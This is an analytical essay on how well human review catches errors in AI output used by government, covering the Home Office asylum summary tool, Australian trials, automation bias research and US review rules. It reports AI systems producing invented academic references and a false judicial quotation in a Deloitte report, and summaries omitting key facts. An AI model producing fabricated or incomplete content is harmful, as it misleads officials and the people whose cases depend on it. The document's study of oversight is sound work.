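In April 2026 MPs asked Alex Norris, the asylum minister until that July, what would happen when the summary tool left the pilot stage. His answers were inconsistent about whether it already had. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, wrote on April 13 that the tool would follow later that month. A week later, he described two tools as "in use" but said in the same answer that the summary tool had not yet been rolled out. On April 28 he wrote in one answer that it "has not yet been operationalised" and in another that it had become operational on April 27.

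The most likely explanation for that last conflict is that officials drafted one answer before the launch and did not update it. The MP's question behind the first of those two answers dates from April 20, and the question behind the other dates from April 24. The tool has been in operation since late April. The Open Rights Group also dates the launch to April 2026, and the department has since disclosed checks on summaries from live cases.

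One question was how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers had to read all the evidence, that routine quality checks covered whether they had considered every document, and that the department was still working out feedback arrangements. He did not mention specialists screening summaries before caseworkers saw them, as they had in the pilot.

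Later disclosures show that specialists no longer screen every summary. Between April and July, they checked 203 summaries, or about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that the 70,000 is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the department's average monthly caseload by four, because the department has not said how many summaries the tool produced. Even if only one case in four had a summary, the share checked would be just over 1%. The Open Rights Group's statement that there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries is overstated, because its own report counts these checks.

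Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The specialists had presumably flagged the other 19 without failing them. Summaries that fail or are flagged go to a second review. Specialists had done 56 of these reviews, and 30 summaries failed again, so confirmed failures make up 15% of the sample.

The Open Rights Group calls both figures significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, but the comparison is uncertain. The department has not explained how it chose the summaries, and even if the sample was random, the true rate of confirmed failures could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%. The definition of failure has also changed. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. Now a summary fails if a specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for factual consistency, according to a disclosure that Illingworth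 quotes.

The form also has a question on whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a bad score on this question cannot make a summary fail. The summary that mentions the traffic offence and not the church could get a very low score for relevance and still pass, provided the specialist thought it gave a useful overview. Omission is one of the two faults for which the pilot's specialists removed summaries, so the present form may undercount omissions, which a caseworker cannot see by reading the summary.

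Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if there were only 17,500 summaries, a 15% failure rate would mean about 2,600 were unfit, so caseworkers either missed nearly all of them or noticed them without reporting them. Both explanations are plausible. A caseworker who spots an error and relies on the transcript instead has reviewed the summary properly, but the department doesn't learn about the error unless the caseworker reports it.

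Norris said in April that specialists were still testing the search tool with the team that writes the country notes. EIN reported that his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped by August.

Some AI text gets no planned check because caseworkers are not supposed to produce it. Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters, and managers said they had dealt with these incidents. In the inspectors' survey of July 2025, 38 of 252 caseworkers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones in interviews or decisions. Of the 138 who gave an opinion on the accuracy and relevance of the AI tools they had used, about half were positive and 15% were negative.

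### Objections and replies

Critics and ministers disagree most about what the caseworker's own check involves. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, say that caseworkers have no duty to verify AI outputs against the original material, while ministers say that caseworkers must read all the evidence. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript, as required, without comparing it line by line with the summary. A careful reader would still come across the second detention.

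Illingworth objects that the two official claims are in tension. Caseworkers save the 23 minutes by reviewing transcripts faster, so "the saving exists to the extent that the summary replaces the record." The objection is strong but not conclusive, because someone who already knows the outline of a story reads it faster. Caseworkers who return to a claim after some weeks may need only a reminder, and caseworkers in the pilot did describe the summary as a refresher. But a log of minutes can't show whether a caseworker read all 50 pages briskly or skipped 15 of them. The department could find out by asking caseworkers about details that appear in the transcript but not in the summary.

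Claimants could catch many errors themselves, since the woman in the example knows why the police detained her. They may correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the AI summary. Turley wrote in August that claimants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. Norris had justified this in April by saying that the department gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, whether or not they use AI. That is consistent, but it's a weak defence, because a new step that fails in perhaps 15% of sampled cases gives the department more reason to show claimants the result than most of its older tools did.

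The Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that the search tool produces "summaries of summaries", because the country notes are already summaries, and that a qualification can disappear at either stage. As a safeguard, the Home Office requires caseworkers to open the full note before relying on it. In the pilot, users said the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, which at least makes the safeguard practical, though it doesn't help caseworkers find a relevant note that the tool left out.

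The campaigners also question whether the tools have sped up the system. According to EIN, they found that the monthly number of initial decisions fell by about 42% after April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025, while the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. These figures don't support the claim that the tools save time, but they don't show that the tools caused the slowdown either, because the number of caseworkers, the mix of claims and the department's priorities can all affect both figures.

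Little other evidence is public. In June 2026, the ICO's decision notice *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) allowed the department to withhold material about the evaluation of the pilots. In *Asylum*, another ministerial answer, Tapp (2026) said that the department intended to publish its equality assessments after the summary tool's launch but had not decided whether to publish its data protection assessments. The Open Rights Group has since received the data protection assessments, but only in redacted form. The group also commissioned a legal opinion, reported by EIN, that using the tools may be unlawful.

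Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) includes the department's latest reply. A spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", and that the department will publish updated evaluations. The borders inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections, but would not confirm that they will cover the tools. An inspector could learn far more than another user survey would show by taking a few hundred closed cases, comparing each summary with its transcript and checking whether any omission carried over into the decision.

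### An older trial against human summaries

The Home Office pilot included no human-written summaries, so it could not show whether staff would have made fewer errors than the AI. Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, had run that comparison a few months earlier. From January 15 to February 16, 2024, Amazon Web Services, hired by ASIC, tested AI summaries of public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, according to the regulator's description on interest.co.nz.

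Assessors scored AI and staff summaries against the same criteria without being told which were which. Futurism reported that the staff summaries scored 81% and the AI summaries 47%. The gap was much wider for substance than for style. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* gives the AI 10 points out of 15 for coherence and consistency, against 12 for the staff, but only 5 for picking out recommendations on conflicts of interest. The AI was particularly bad at finding references to ASIC in a long document, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

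Three of the five assessors said they had guessed that some of the summaries came from AI, so the scoring was not fully blind. The model's age is a larger problem and makes the 47% result unsuitable for judging current systems. The trial used Llama2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and Amazon noted that better models had come out even during the trial. ASIC also expected later models to do better, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*.

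The assessors' comments remain more useful than the scores. They thought the AI summaries might create extra work, because staff would have to check facts and go back to the original submissions, which often made the point more clearly. A newer tool might have the same problem, depending on how long the checking takes and how many errors it finds, and the trial's design would still be a good way to find out. The Home Office could have a few caseworkers summarise 50 old transcripts by hand, mix these with AI summaries of the same interviews, and ask specialists to mark them all on the same form. If the human summaries also failed 15% of the time, the case against the tool would look much weaker.

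### Counting reviewers' changes

The best public counts of reviewers' corrections come from Consult, a tool that the UK government's Incubator for AI built to analyse public consultations. Consult reads the responses to each question, proposes a list of themes, and assigns one or more themes to every response. A reviewer can then add or remove themes.

*Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that reviewers changed Consult's themes for 40% of responses to a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. In a larger test, on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about health and disability benefits, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses and changed the themes for 27% of them.

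The evaluations also give an F1 score, which combines two proportions. P is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer kept, and R is the share of the reviewer's final themes that Consult had already found:

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

If Consult assigns three themes to a response and the reviewer deletes one and adds none, precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. The overall F1 scores were 0.76 for the Scottish consultation and 0.816 for the benefits consultation. F1 weights all themes equally, so wrongly adding "cost" counts as much as missing "a clinic injured me".

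A reviewer's change does not always correct an error, since people often disagree about what a response means. In the benefits consultation, two reviewers gave identical themes to only 65% of responses, while a single reviewer left Consult's themes unchanged for 73%. If both reviewers started from Consult's themes, a gap like this is to be expected even if Consult was no more reliable than they were. If each reviewer left 73% of responses unchanged, independently of the other, both would leave the same response unchanged about 53% of the time, and they would agree on the rest only when they happened to make the same change. To compare Consult with people fairly, some reviewers would have to choose themes without seeing Consult's first.

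The reviews in the Scottish evaluation were also quick, with a median of 23 seconds, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*. That is enough time to review a response like "ban it" but little time for three paragraphs about a botched procedure, so some of the unchanged 60% may have needed changes.

In Scotland, reviewers changed two responses in five, but this had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. Consult's mistakes must have largely cancelled out, or been distributed in a way that didn't reorder the themes. An official who wants to know the most common concerns could reasonably check only a sample of the responses. Asylum claims are different because each claimant gets a separate decision, so a summary that omits one woman's second detention is not offset by another that exaggerates someone else's. Even in a consultation, a ranking of themes is a poor way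 to find the one doctor who has noticed a dangerous product, so someone still has to read the responses for such warnings.

### Deloitte's invented references

Human review can also fail when an agency buys the finished document. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report that Deloitte's Australian firm had written under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report covered a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. It cited academic works that did not exist and quoted words a judge had never written, the Associated Press reported that October.

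Deloitte's staff and the department's officials both had the report before it went online, but the errors remained. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found them and alerted the media. One reference credited a law professor at the same university with a book outside her field that Rudge had never heard of. Someone without Rudge's background could have found the error by searching a library catalogue, but would have had less reason to search for that book among all the ordinary-looking references.

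The department replaced the report in early October. The new version dropped the false quotation and the invented works, and disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model through Microsoft's Azure service. Deloitte confirmed that some references had been wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

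That last statement is less reassuring than it sounds. If a finding relied on an invented study, someone should check whether it still holds without the study, and if it never did, the reference did not support it in the first place. An agency that buys such a report can protect itself with fairly little effort. Looking up 140 references at five minutes each takes about 12 hours, and an official could require the contractor to supply a copy of every cited page before paying the final invoice.

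## How reliably reviewers catch AI errors

Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the invented references in Deloitte's report, while specialists in the asylum pilot stopped 9% of the summaries. An agency deciding whether to pay for review needs a more general estimate of how many errors will remain after it. That number depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch, and how often reviewers change something that was right.

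### The errors that remain after review

Suppose an AI system produces N outputs, and a share e of them contain an error. Reviewers fix a share c of the faulty outputs (the catch rate) and spoil a share f of the correct ones (the false-correction rate). The number of faulty outputs after review is:

errors left = N × e × (1 − c) + N × (1 − e) × f

The first part is the number of errors reviewers miss, and the second is the number they add. In a hypothetical office, reviewers catch 70% of errors and introduce errors into 2% of correct outputs. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs in this office, first with the asylum pilot's 9% as the error rate and then with 1%.

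| | 9% faulty | 1% faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors before review | 90 | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 27 | 3 |
| Errors that reviewers add | 18 | 20 |
| Errors after review | 45 | 23 |

The same reviewers, working equally carefully, halve the number of errors in the first case but more than double it in the second. This is because the second case has only ten errors to fix and 990 correct outputs that reviewers could wrongly change.

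Review removes more errors than it adds when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f, or equivalently when:

e > f ÷ (c + f)

For this office, the break-even error rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.72, or about 2.8%. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, reviewers who catch 70% of its errors reduce the total number of errors only if they wrongly change less than about 0.7% of its correct outputs.

The formula counts all errors equally, although some do more harm than others. A linguist who restores a missing "not" but replaces a good word with a slightly worse one has clearly improved the text. In the 1% case, reviewers remove seven errors and add about twenty, so the review is still worthwhile if the errors they remove are on average at least three times as harmful as those they add.

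### Automation bias

Reviewers often miss errors they know enough to catch. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong guidance, as when a linguist accepts the mistranslation "I saw Marcos leave the warehouse" because the English reads well. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a translator who opens only the segments flagged by quality-estimation software may miss errors in the rest.

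Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that failures in the Patriot air-defence missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. The established practice was to default to the automated settings.

People can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. When the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. Automation bias lowers the catch rate and algorithm aversion raises the false-correction rate, so telling reviewers to be more suspicious may improve one rate but worsen the other.

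Some over-reliance comes from the organisation rather than the reviewer. Kahn and colleagues note that an organisation's standard procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If a manager allows half a minute to check a page-long summary, reviewers will almost certainly catch few of the errors, whatever their attitude.

Automation bias also makes rare errors harder to catch. Reviewers are more tempted to skim when one output in a hundred is faulty than when one in eleven is, because careful checking more often turns up nothing. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy was constantly very high than with aids whose accuracy varied.

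Suppose a new model cuts the invented office's error rate from 9% to 1%, and its reviewers relax so much that their catch rate drops from 70% to 40%. They now miss six errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 27. The office is still better off with the new model, but missed errors fall only 4.5-fold while the model's own errors fall ninefold. The office also can't rely on the catch rate it measured with the old model.

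### Experiments with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to AI advice in a national-security task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

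People changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People who had got every practice picture wrong switched after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right. People also switched more often when the pictures were harder.

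These figures measure how much participants relied on advice, not how often they caught errors, because switching was the right choice whenever the advice was correct and their first answer was wrong. The participants were also members of the public, not analysts.

Kahn and colleagues addressed both problems by repeating the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to prove it, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of rounds (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the comparison group (15.0% to 21.3%).

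The cadets also paid more attention than the comparison group to how well tested an adviser was. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing and training" as for one still being tested, while that group treated the two almost alike. This suggests that telling trained reviewers how reliable a tool is could help them decide when to trust it.

Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that the cadets' training explains their results. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice pictures correctly, compared with 52% for the public, and the two surveys were three years apart. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but not for every other difference between West Point cadets and the public. The experiment also tested only errors of commission.

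Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust by a wide margin, because it counts everyone who did not switch answers, apparently including people whose first answer was already right.

A broader meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI working together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

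People may still have done better with AI than without it. If a person alone is right 60% of the time, an AI alone 80%, and the two together 75%, the combination counts as a loss because it is worse than the AI alone, even though it is much better than the person. The experiments are also fairly old. ChatGPT had been public for only seven months when the search period ended, so few of the experiments can have involved checking text written by a modern language model.

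### Checking text

A page of text may contain dozens of claims, and the reviewer has to decide which to check. More recent studies of translation are closer to this work than the aircraft pictures are. Reviewers like the visitors without strong Spanish in Xiao and colleagues' 2025 museum experiment may almost never catch a missing "not".

Popov and colleagues' 2026 figures allow a rough estimate for people who know both languages. If the study's professional translators found every error, the annotators who spent 34 seconds per segment caught about 14% of the errors, and the group that spent two and a half minutes caught about 72%, though the groups differed in more than time. The professionals presumably missed some errors too, which would make the true catch rates lower.

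The gap is large enough to change the result of the earlier example. If 9% of 1,000 outputs contain errors, reviewers who catch 14% of the errors and spoil 2% of the correct outputs raise the number of errors from 90 to about 96. A quick review could therefore be worse than none, even when the AI makes mistakes fairly often.

Experienced professionals don't necessarily use AI well. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) reports that Alex Moehring gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists, with disappointing results. They used AI to help them make their own judgments rather than correcting AI drafts, so this is only indirect evidence about review.

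A July 2026 survey by Palmieri and colleagues calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in open-source intelligence. None of the surveyed studies of AI agents tested whether the oversight worked. One of them, by Mukhopadhyay and Luther, proposes checkpoints where an analyst must confirm or override the agent's decision before the agent continues, but does not measure whether analysts catch errors there. Only one person selected and classified the studies, so the survey may have missed a relevant test.

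### The ten threat hunters

Palmieri and colleagues identify only one experiment as directly relevant to whether expert review works. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues asked ten cybersecurity professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, to tell real threat reports from fabricated ones. Threat reports describe hacking groups, their methods and the software flaws they exploit.

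The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports. They gave it the first sentence of a real text and had it write the rest. Each expert then labelled 28 real and 28 fabricated texts as true or fake, without seeing both versions of the same text. The researchers did not allow search engines or other outside sources.

| | Labelled true | Labelled fake |
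| --- | --- | --- |
| 280 judgments of real texts | 206 (74%) | 74 (26%) |
| 280 judgments of fabricated texts | 220 (79%) | 60 (21%) |

The experts accepted the fabricated reports slightly more often than the real ones. Overall they were right 47.5% of the time, a little worse than tossing a coin. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which doesn't match its own table.)

The experts caught 21% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 26% of the real texts. The break-even error rate is therefore 0.26 ÷ (0.21 + 0.26), or about 55%, so under these conditions their review would reduce the number of mistakes only if more than about 55% of the incoming reports were fake. Adding experts of the same kind would not solve the problem. If five voted independently on each text and the majority decided, they would catch only about 7% of the fakes.

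The experts seem to have judged the texts by how they were written. The fabricated texts they caught contained more language errors than those they accepted, and the experts tended to reject texts that gave little context. Current models make very few language errors, so this clue has largely disappeared, and experts who could only read the text might do even worse today.

But the ban on searching took away a reviewer's most useful tool. One sample of the model's output described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, as Russian and based in Moscow, which a quick search would correct. The experiment had only ten participants, but it is good evidence that reading alone is a poor check. Palmieri and colleagues go too far when they take it to suggest that review is ineffective against deliberately false material, because it is weak evidence about reviewers who open the sources.

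It also tested a different problem from the one most reviewers of AI output face. The experts were looking for reports that an adversary might plant, and half the texts were fake. An analyst checking an AI summary is more often looking for one wrong sentence among many correct ones. Palmieri and colleagues recommend studies with at least 30 participants to measure how often analysts find invented claims, planted material and biased framing in AI-assisted work. It would be especially useful to let only half of the participants search, then compare the two groups.

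### Ways to raise the catch rate

Agencies can change how people review AI outputs as well as who reviews them. Much of the evidence on the common review methods is indirect, but it favours some over others.

Making it easy to check a claim against its source has the best support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A link to page 31 of a transcript is therefore probably more useful than the AI's explanation of why its summary is right. Some caseworkers in the asylum pilot missed having such references.

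A source link helps only if the reviewer opens it and reads enough to judge the claim. Palmieri and colleagues reported that 96% of citations but only 92% of facts were accurate in the one open-source intelligence system with a measured rate of invented content. If both figures cover the same claims, at least 4% of the claims had an accurate citation and were still wrong. Links also don't reveal omissions, because a fact left out of a summary, such as a second detention, has no sentence to attach a link to.

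Reviewers who form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with. Everyone in the two aircraft experiments judged first, yet the young members of the public still switched to provably wrong advice in about 18% of the relevant rounds. Judging first is therefore not enough on its own. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much judging first helps.

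How much time reviewers need to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's output depends on the task. An analyst can write down three possible explanations in a few minutes before asking an AI, but translating a document before reading the machine's version removes the reason for using the machine. For long documents, judging first makes most sense on a small random sample, where it also gives the agency an independent measure of the AI's error rate.

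An agency can insert known errors into some outputs and count how many its reviewers find, as the ICO suggests. This is the most direct way to measure the catch rate. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. The agency can estimate the false-correction rate similarly by including outputs that a panel has already confirmed as correct.

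Planting errors might also raise the catch rate by making errors more common. Lyell and Coiera's finding about constantly accurate aids suggests this, though it isn't a test of the method. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, since a reviewer who spots every misspelled name may still miss dropped negations. The software should remove the planted errors before anyone can use the text.

In the invented office, a second independent reader removes fewer errors than the first. The first reader reduces 90 errors to 45. A second with the same rates, who rereads all 1,000 outputs, reduces them to about 33. Further readers bring the number closer to 28 but never below it, because at that point, the break-even rate of 2.8%, each reader adds as many errors as they remove.

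The second reader has much less work if they check only the changes the first reader proposes. At an error rate of 9%, the first reader proposes about 81 changes, of which 18 are bad. If the second reader blocks 70% of the bad changes and wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones, about 34 errors remain. That is almost as good as a complete second reading, for less than a tenth of the work. At an error rate of 1%, checking only the changes leaves about nine errors, whereas a complete second reading leaves 26.

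The Home Office's second review of failed or flagged asylum summaries works in a similar way. At least seven summaries that apparently failed the first check did not fail the second, so the second reviewers sometimes disagree with the first.

A second reader can catch an error that the first reader missed only by checking the unchanged text as well as the changes, and should preferably know something that the first reader does not. The Israeli officer who noticed that the word for a rocket-launcher grip had been mistranslated as "payment" was in effect a second reader, but was there only by chance.

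Software can check every output at little cost. Palmieri and colleagues describe Verify-and-Edit, a method that compares each claim in a model's reasoning with outside sources and revises those that fail. It improved exact-match scores by 4.5% and 5.9% on two sets of general-knowledge questions. These gains are modest and don't come from intelligence work, but they support checking claims against sources rather than asking a model whether its own text looks right.

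In *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), Kellogg, Ye and colleagues propose a two-stage version for hospitals, in which models screen outputs frequently and cheaply and people review the flagged cases. A false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time but doesn't damage the text, provided the reviewer recognises it as false. However, people may stop looking at anything the software has not flagged, and so make errors of omission. Kellogg and colleagues therefore want hospitals to validate the checking models and keep overseeing them. The paper does not test this proposal. An agency that adopts it could use planted errors to test both the checking model and its human reviewers.

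Kellogg and colleagues also suggest pooling errors from different tasks that use the same ability. In their example, a hospital uses AI to write three kinds of summary, and each kind occasionally leaves out information. The omissions are too rare to stand out in any one kind, but the combined records show that they happen when the input is too long. A ministry that uses one model to summarise interviews, complaints and consultation responses could pool its errors in the same way.

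### When the AI is better than the reviewer

Some critics argue that human review can lower quality where AI is better at the task. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, draws this conclusion from the meta-analysis. Where people working alone did worse than the AI, giving them the final decision produced worse results than leaving it to the AI, probably because people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI. One of the tasks was detecting fake reviews, at which the AI alone was 73% accurate. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, combining people and AI is most likely to succeed where people outperform the AI, and in creating content.

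This objection will probably become more important as models improve, since a lower error rate leaves reviewers fewer errors to fix and more correct text that they could make worse. But being better at one task doesn't make an AI better at the whole job. Palmieri and colleagues compare two tests of cybersecurity knowledge. On 2,000 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 91%, against an average of 72% for 30 human experts. When researchers had models sort real articles, search for more information and draft threat reports, no model met analysts' standards across the whole process. Both tests used older models, and current ones would surely do better, but the comparison still shows why an agency should test the AI on the work it will actually do.

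Defenders of review reply that it has other purposes, such as making a named person answerable for any official document that harms someone. But that only requires the person to sign off on the document, so it is a poor reason to have anyone rewrite sentences.

The other purpose of review is to supply context that the AI lacks, which is a much better argument for it. A model may write better than the analyst but have no information that the union renewed its truce last week, or translate better than the linguist but have no information that these particular callers never talk about watermelons. Its higher average score doesn't help when the missing fact wasn't in anything it received.

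This suggests letting reviewers change an output only when they can point to a source that contradicts it or a fact that the AI did not have. They would pass other doubts to someone else. They would probably fix slightly fewer errors but make far fewer false corrections. If the rule lowered the catch rate from 70% to 60% and the false-correction rate from 2% to 0.2%, review of 1,000 outputs containing ten errors would reduce the errors to about six instead of increasing them to about 23.

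To check whether its reviewers help, an agency can keep the versions from before and after review for a few hundred outputs. Specialists who don't know which is which can then grade both versions against the sources. If the reviewed versions contain more serious errors than the unreviewed ones, the agency should change the review process before spending more on it.

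## Laws and policies that require human review

Most laws and policies on human review specify when a person must be involved, and some also specify who that person must be. They rarely specify what the reviewer must compare or how many errors the reviewer must catch. Few require an agency to compare reviewed and unreviewed text, which could show whether its reviewers help. Most of these laws and policies also exempt intelligence work.

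### The main US rule

Most US agencies must follow the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to government services.

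The memorandum lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One is translation when the responses are legally binding or the interaction "directly informs an agency decision or action". Others include risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking asylum or entry, and decisions about who qualifies for benefits.

An agency can't take a use out of the high-impact category just by adding a reviewer, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. It can, however, decide that the output isn't a principal basis for the decision. If an asylum officer has an interview, country evidence and one machine-translated letter, the agency could argue that the letter is only a small part of the file. An official must submit that argument in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows.

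For high-impact uses, agencies must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and collect feedback. They must also ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". When appropriate, people affected by a decision must have access to "a timely human review and a chance to appeal".

These laws and policies don't require a person to read every output, or a translation reviewer to know the source language. M-25-21 doesn't explicitly prevent an agency from assigning an officer who reads no Spanish to oversee Spanish translations, though that arrangement hardly seems "suitable". Like the museum visitors who didn't know Spanish, the officer would probably miss both clumsy wording and changes of meaning.

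The Office of Management and Budget has stricter rules for paperwork. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must examine the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. These records cover the whole system, so an agency could keep all of them and still be unable to show who checked a particular translation or what they changed.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. The budget office applies this sanction inside the government. The memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so an asylum seeker could not sue an agency merely for ignoring the memorandum.

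Agencies can avoid the practices in two ways. A pilot is exempt if it is small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report a waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. A shortage of translators might well count as such an impediment, and a waiver would then remove the requirement in the offices where unchecked translations are accumulating.

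### Health care and the push for AI translation

Health-care providers face a much more specific duty. The eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a page of the online federal regulations, covers health programmes that the federal government funds or runs, which includes most hospitals. If such a programme uses machine translation, a "qualified human translator" must review the result in any of three situations:

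- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of someone with limited English
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Any one of these conditions is enough to require review. "Do not take these tablets with alcohol" is simple language, but it needs review because its accuracy is essential. A friendly letter full of idioms needs review even if little depends on it. A rule based only on the difficulty of the text, or only on its importance, would miss one of these cases.

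The regulations define a qualified translator as someone with proven proficiency in both written languages who can translate accurately, use any necessary specialist terms and follow professional ethics. A bilingual receptionist whose skills nobody has assessed would not qualify. The same page allows an unqualified adult to interpret temporarily in an emergency but includes no similar exception for unreviewed machine translation.

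The health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule. The paragraph on machine translation doesn't require a record of the review or set a minimum standard for it, so a hospital could comply by having a qualified translator skim the text. The translator would still have the knowledge to notice a missing "not".

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down gender identity provisions of the 2024 rule that contains this translation requirement. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rule's other provisions remain in force, and the translation requirement was still in the code on July 20, 2026.

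In the Department of Justice memo *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (July 14, 2025), the attorney general encouraged agencies to run services only in English where the law allows it, and to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" elsewhere. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) described the memo as part of an effort to cut multilingual services that the department considers non-essential.

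The memo does not require human review. Under it, agencies that consider a multilingual service critical to their mission should translate the information accurately and add a note that the English version is authoritative. That note leaves the reader to bear the consequences of a translation error. If a Spanish notice gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, the agency can point to the English version, even though the reader needed the translation to understand it.

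The executive order behind the memo also revoked a 2000 order on services for people with limited English. Older federal advice to have a competent translator check every translation drew on that order, so the advice has lost part of its basis.

The memo requires agencies to comply with applicable law, so the health-care rule and M-25-21 remain in force. A hospital still needs a translator for its consent forms, but a national park can publish an AI translation of its opening hours without review.

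The Justice Department promised new draft guidance within 180 days (by January 10, 2026), but it does not seem to have published any. Agencies were apparently still acting on the memo in mid-2026. *DHS Rescinded Its Title VI Language Access Guidance*, a blog post by Dynamic Language, reports that the Labor Department withdrew parts of its own regulations that July. Dynamic Language sells translation services, so its post is weak evidence of how far the changes go.

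### National security

M-25-21 excludes intelligence work in two ways. Its required practices for high-impact AI do not apply to intelligence agencies, even for an ordinary personnel system, although the budget office encourages those agencies to follow them. And no part of the memorandum covers AI in any agency's national security systems, which are broadly those used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information.

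In October 2024, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, with a companion White House document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework set separate rules for AI in national security systems, banning some uses and requiring minimum practices for other risky ones. Agencies could not let AI make the final determination of someone's immigration status. They also could not distribute intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they gave readers enough warning that it was.

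That second ban was still in force when the CIA disclosed its first AI-generated intelligence report in April 2026. It is unclear from the coverage whether the report carried a warning, or whether it needed one, since it may not have been analysis.

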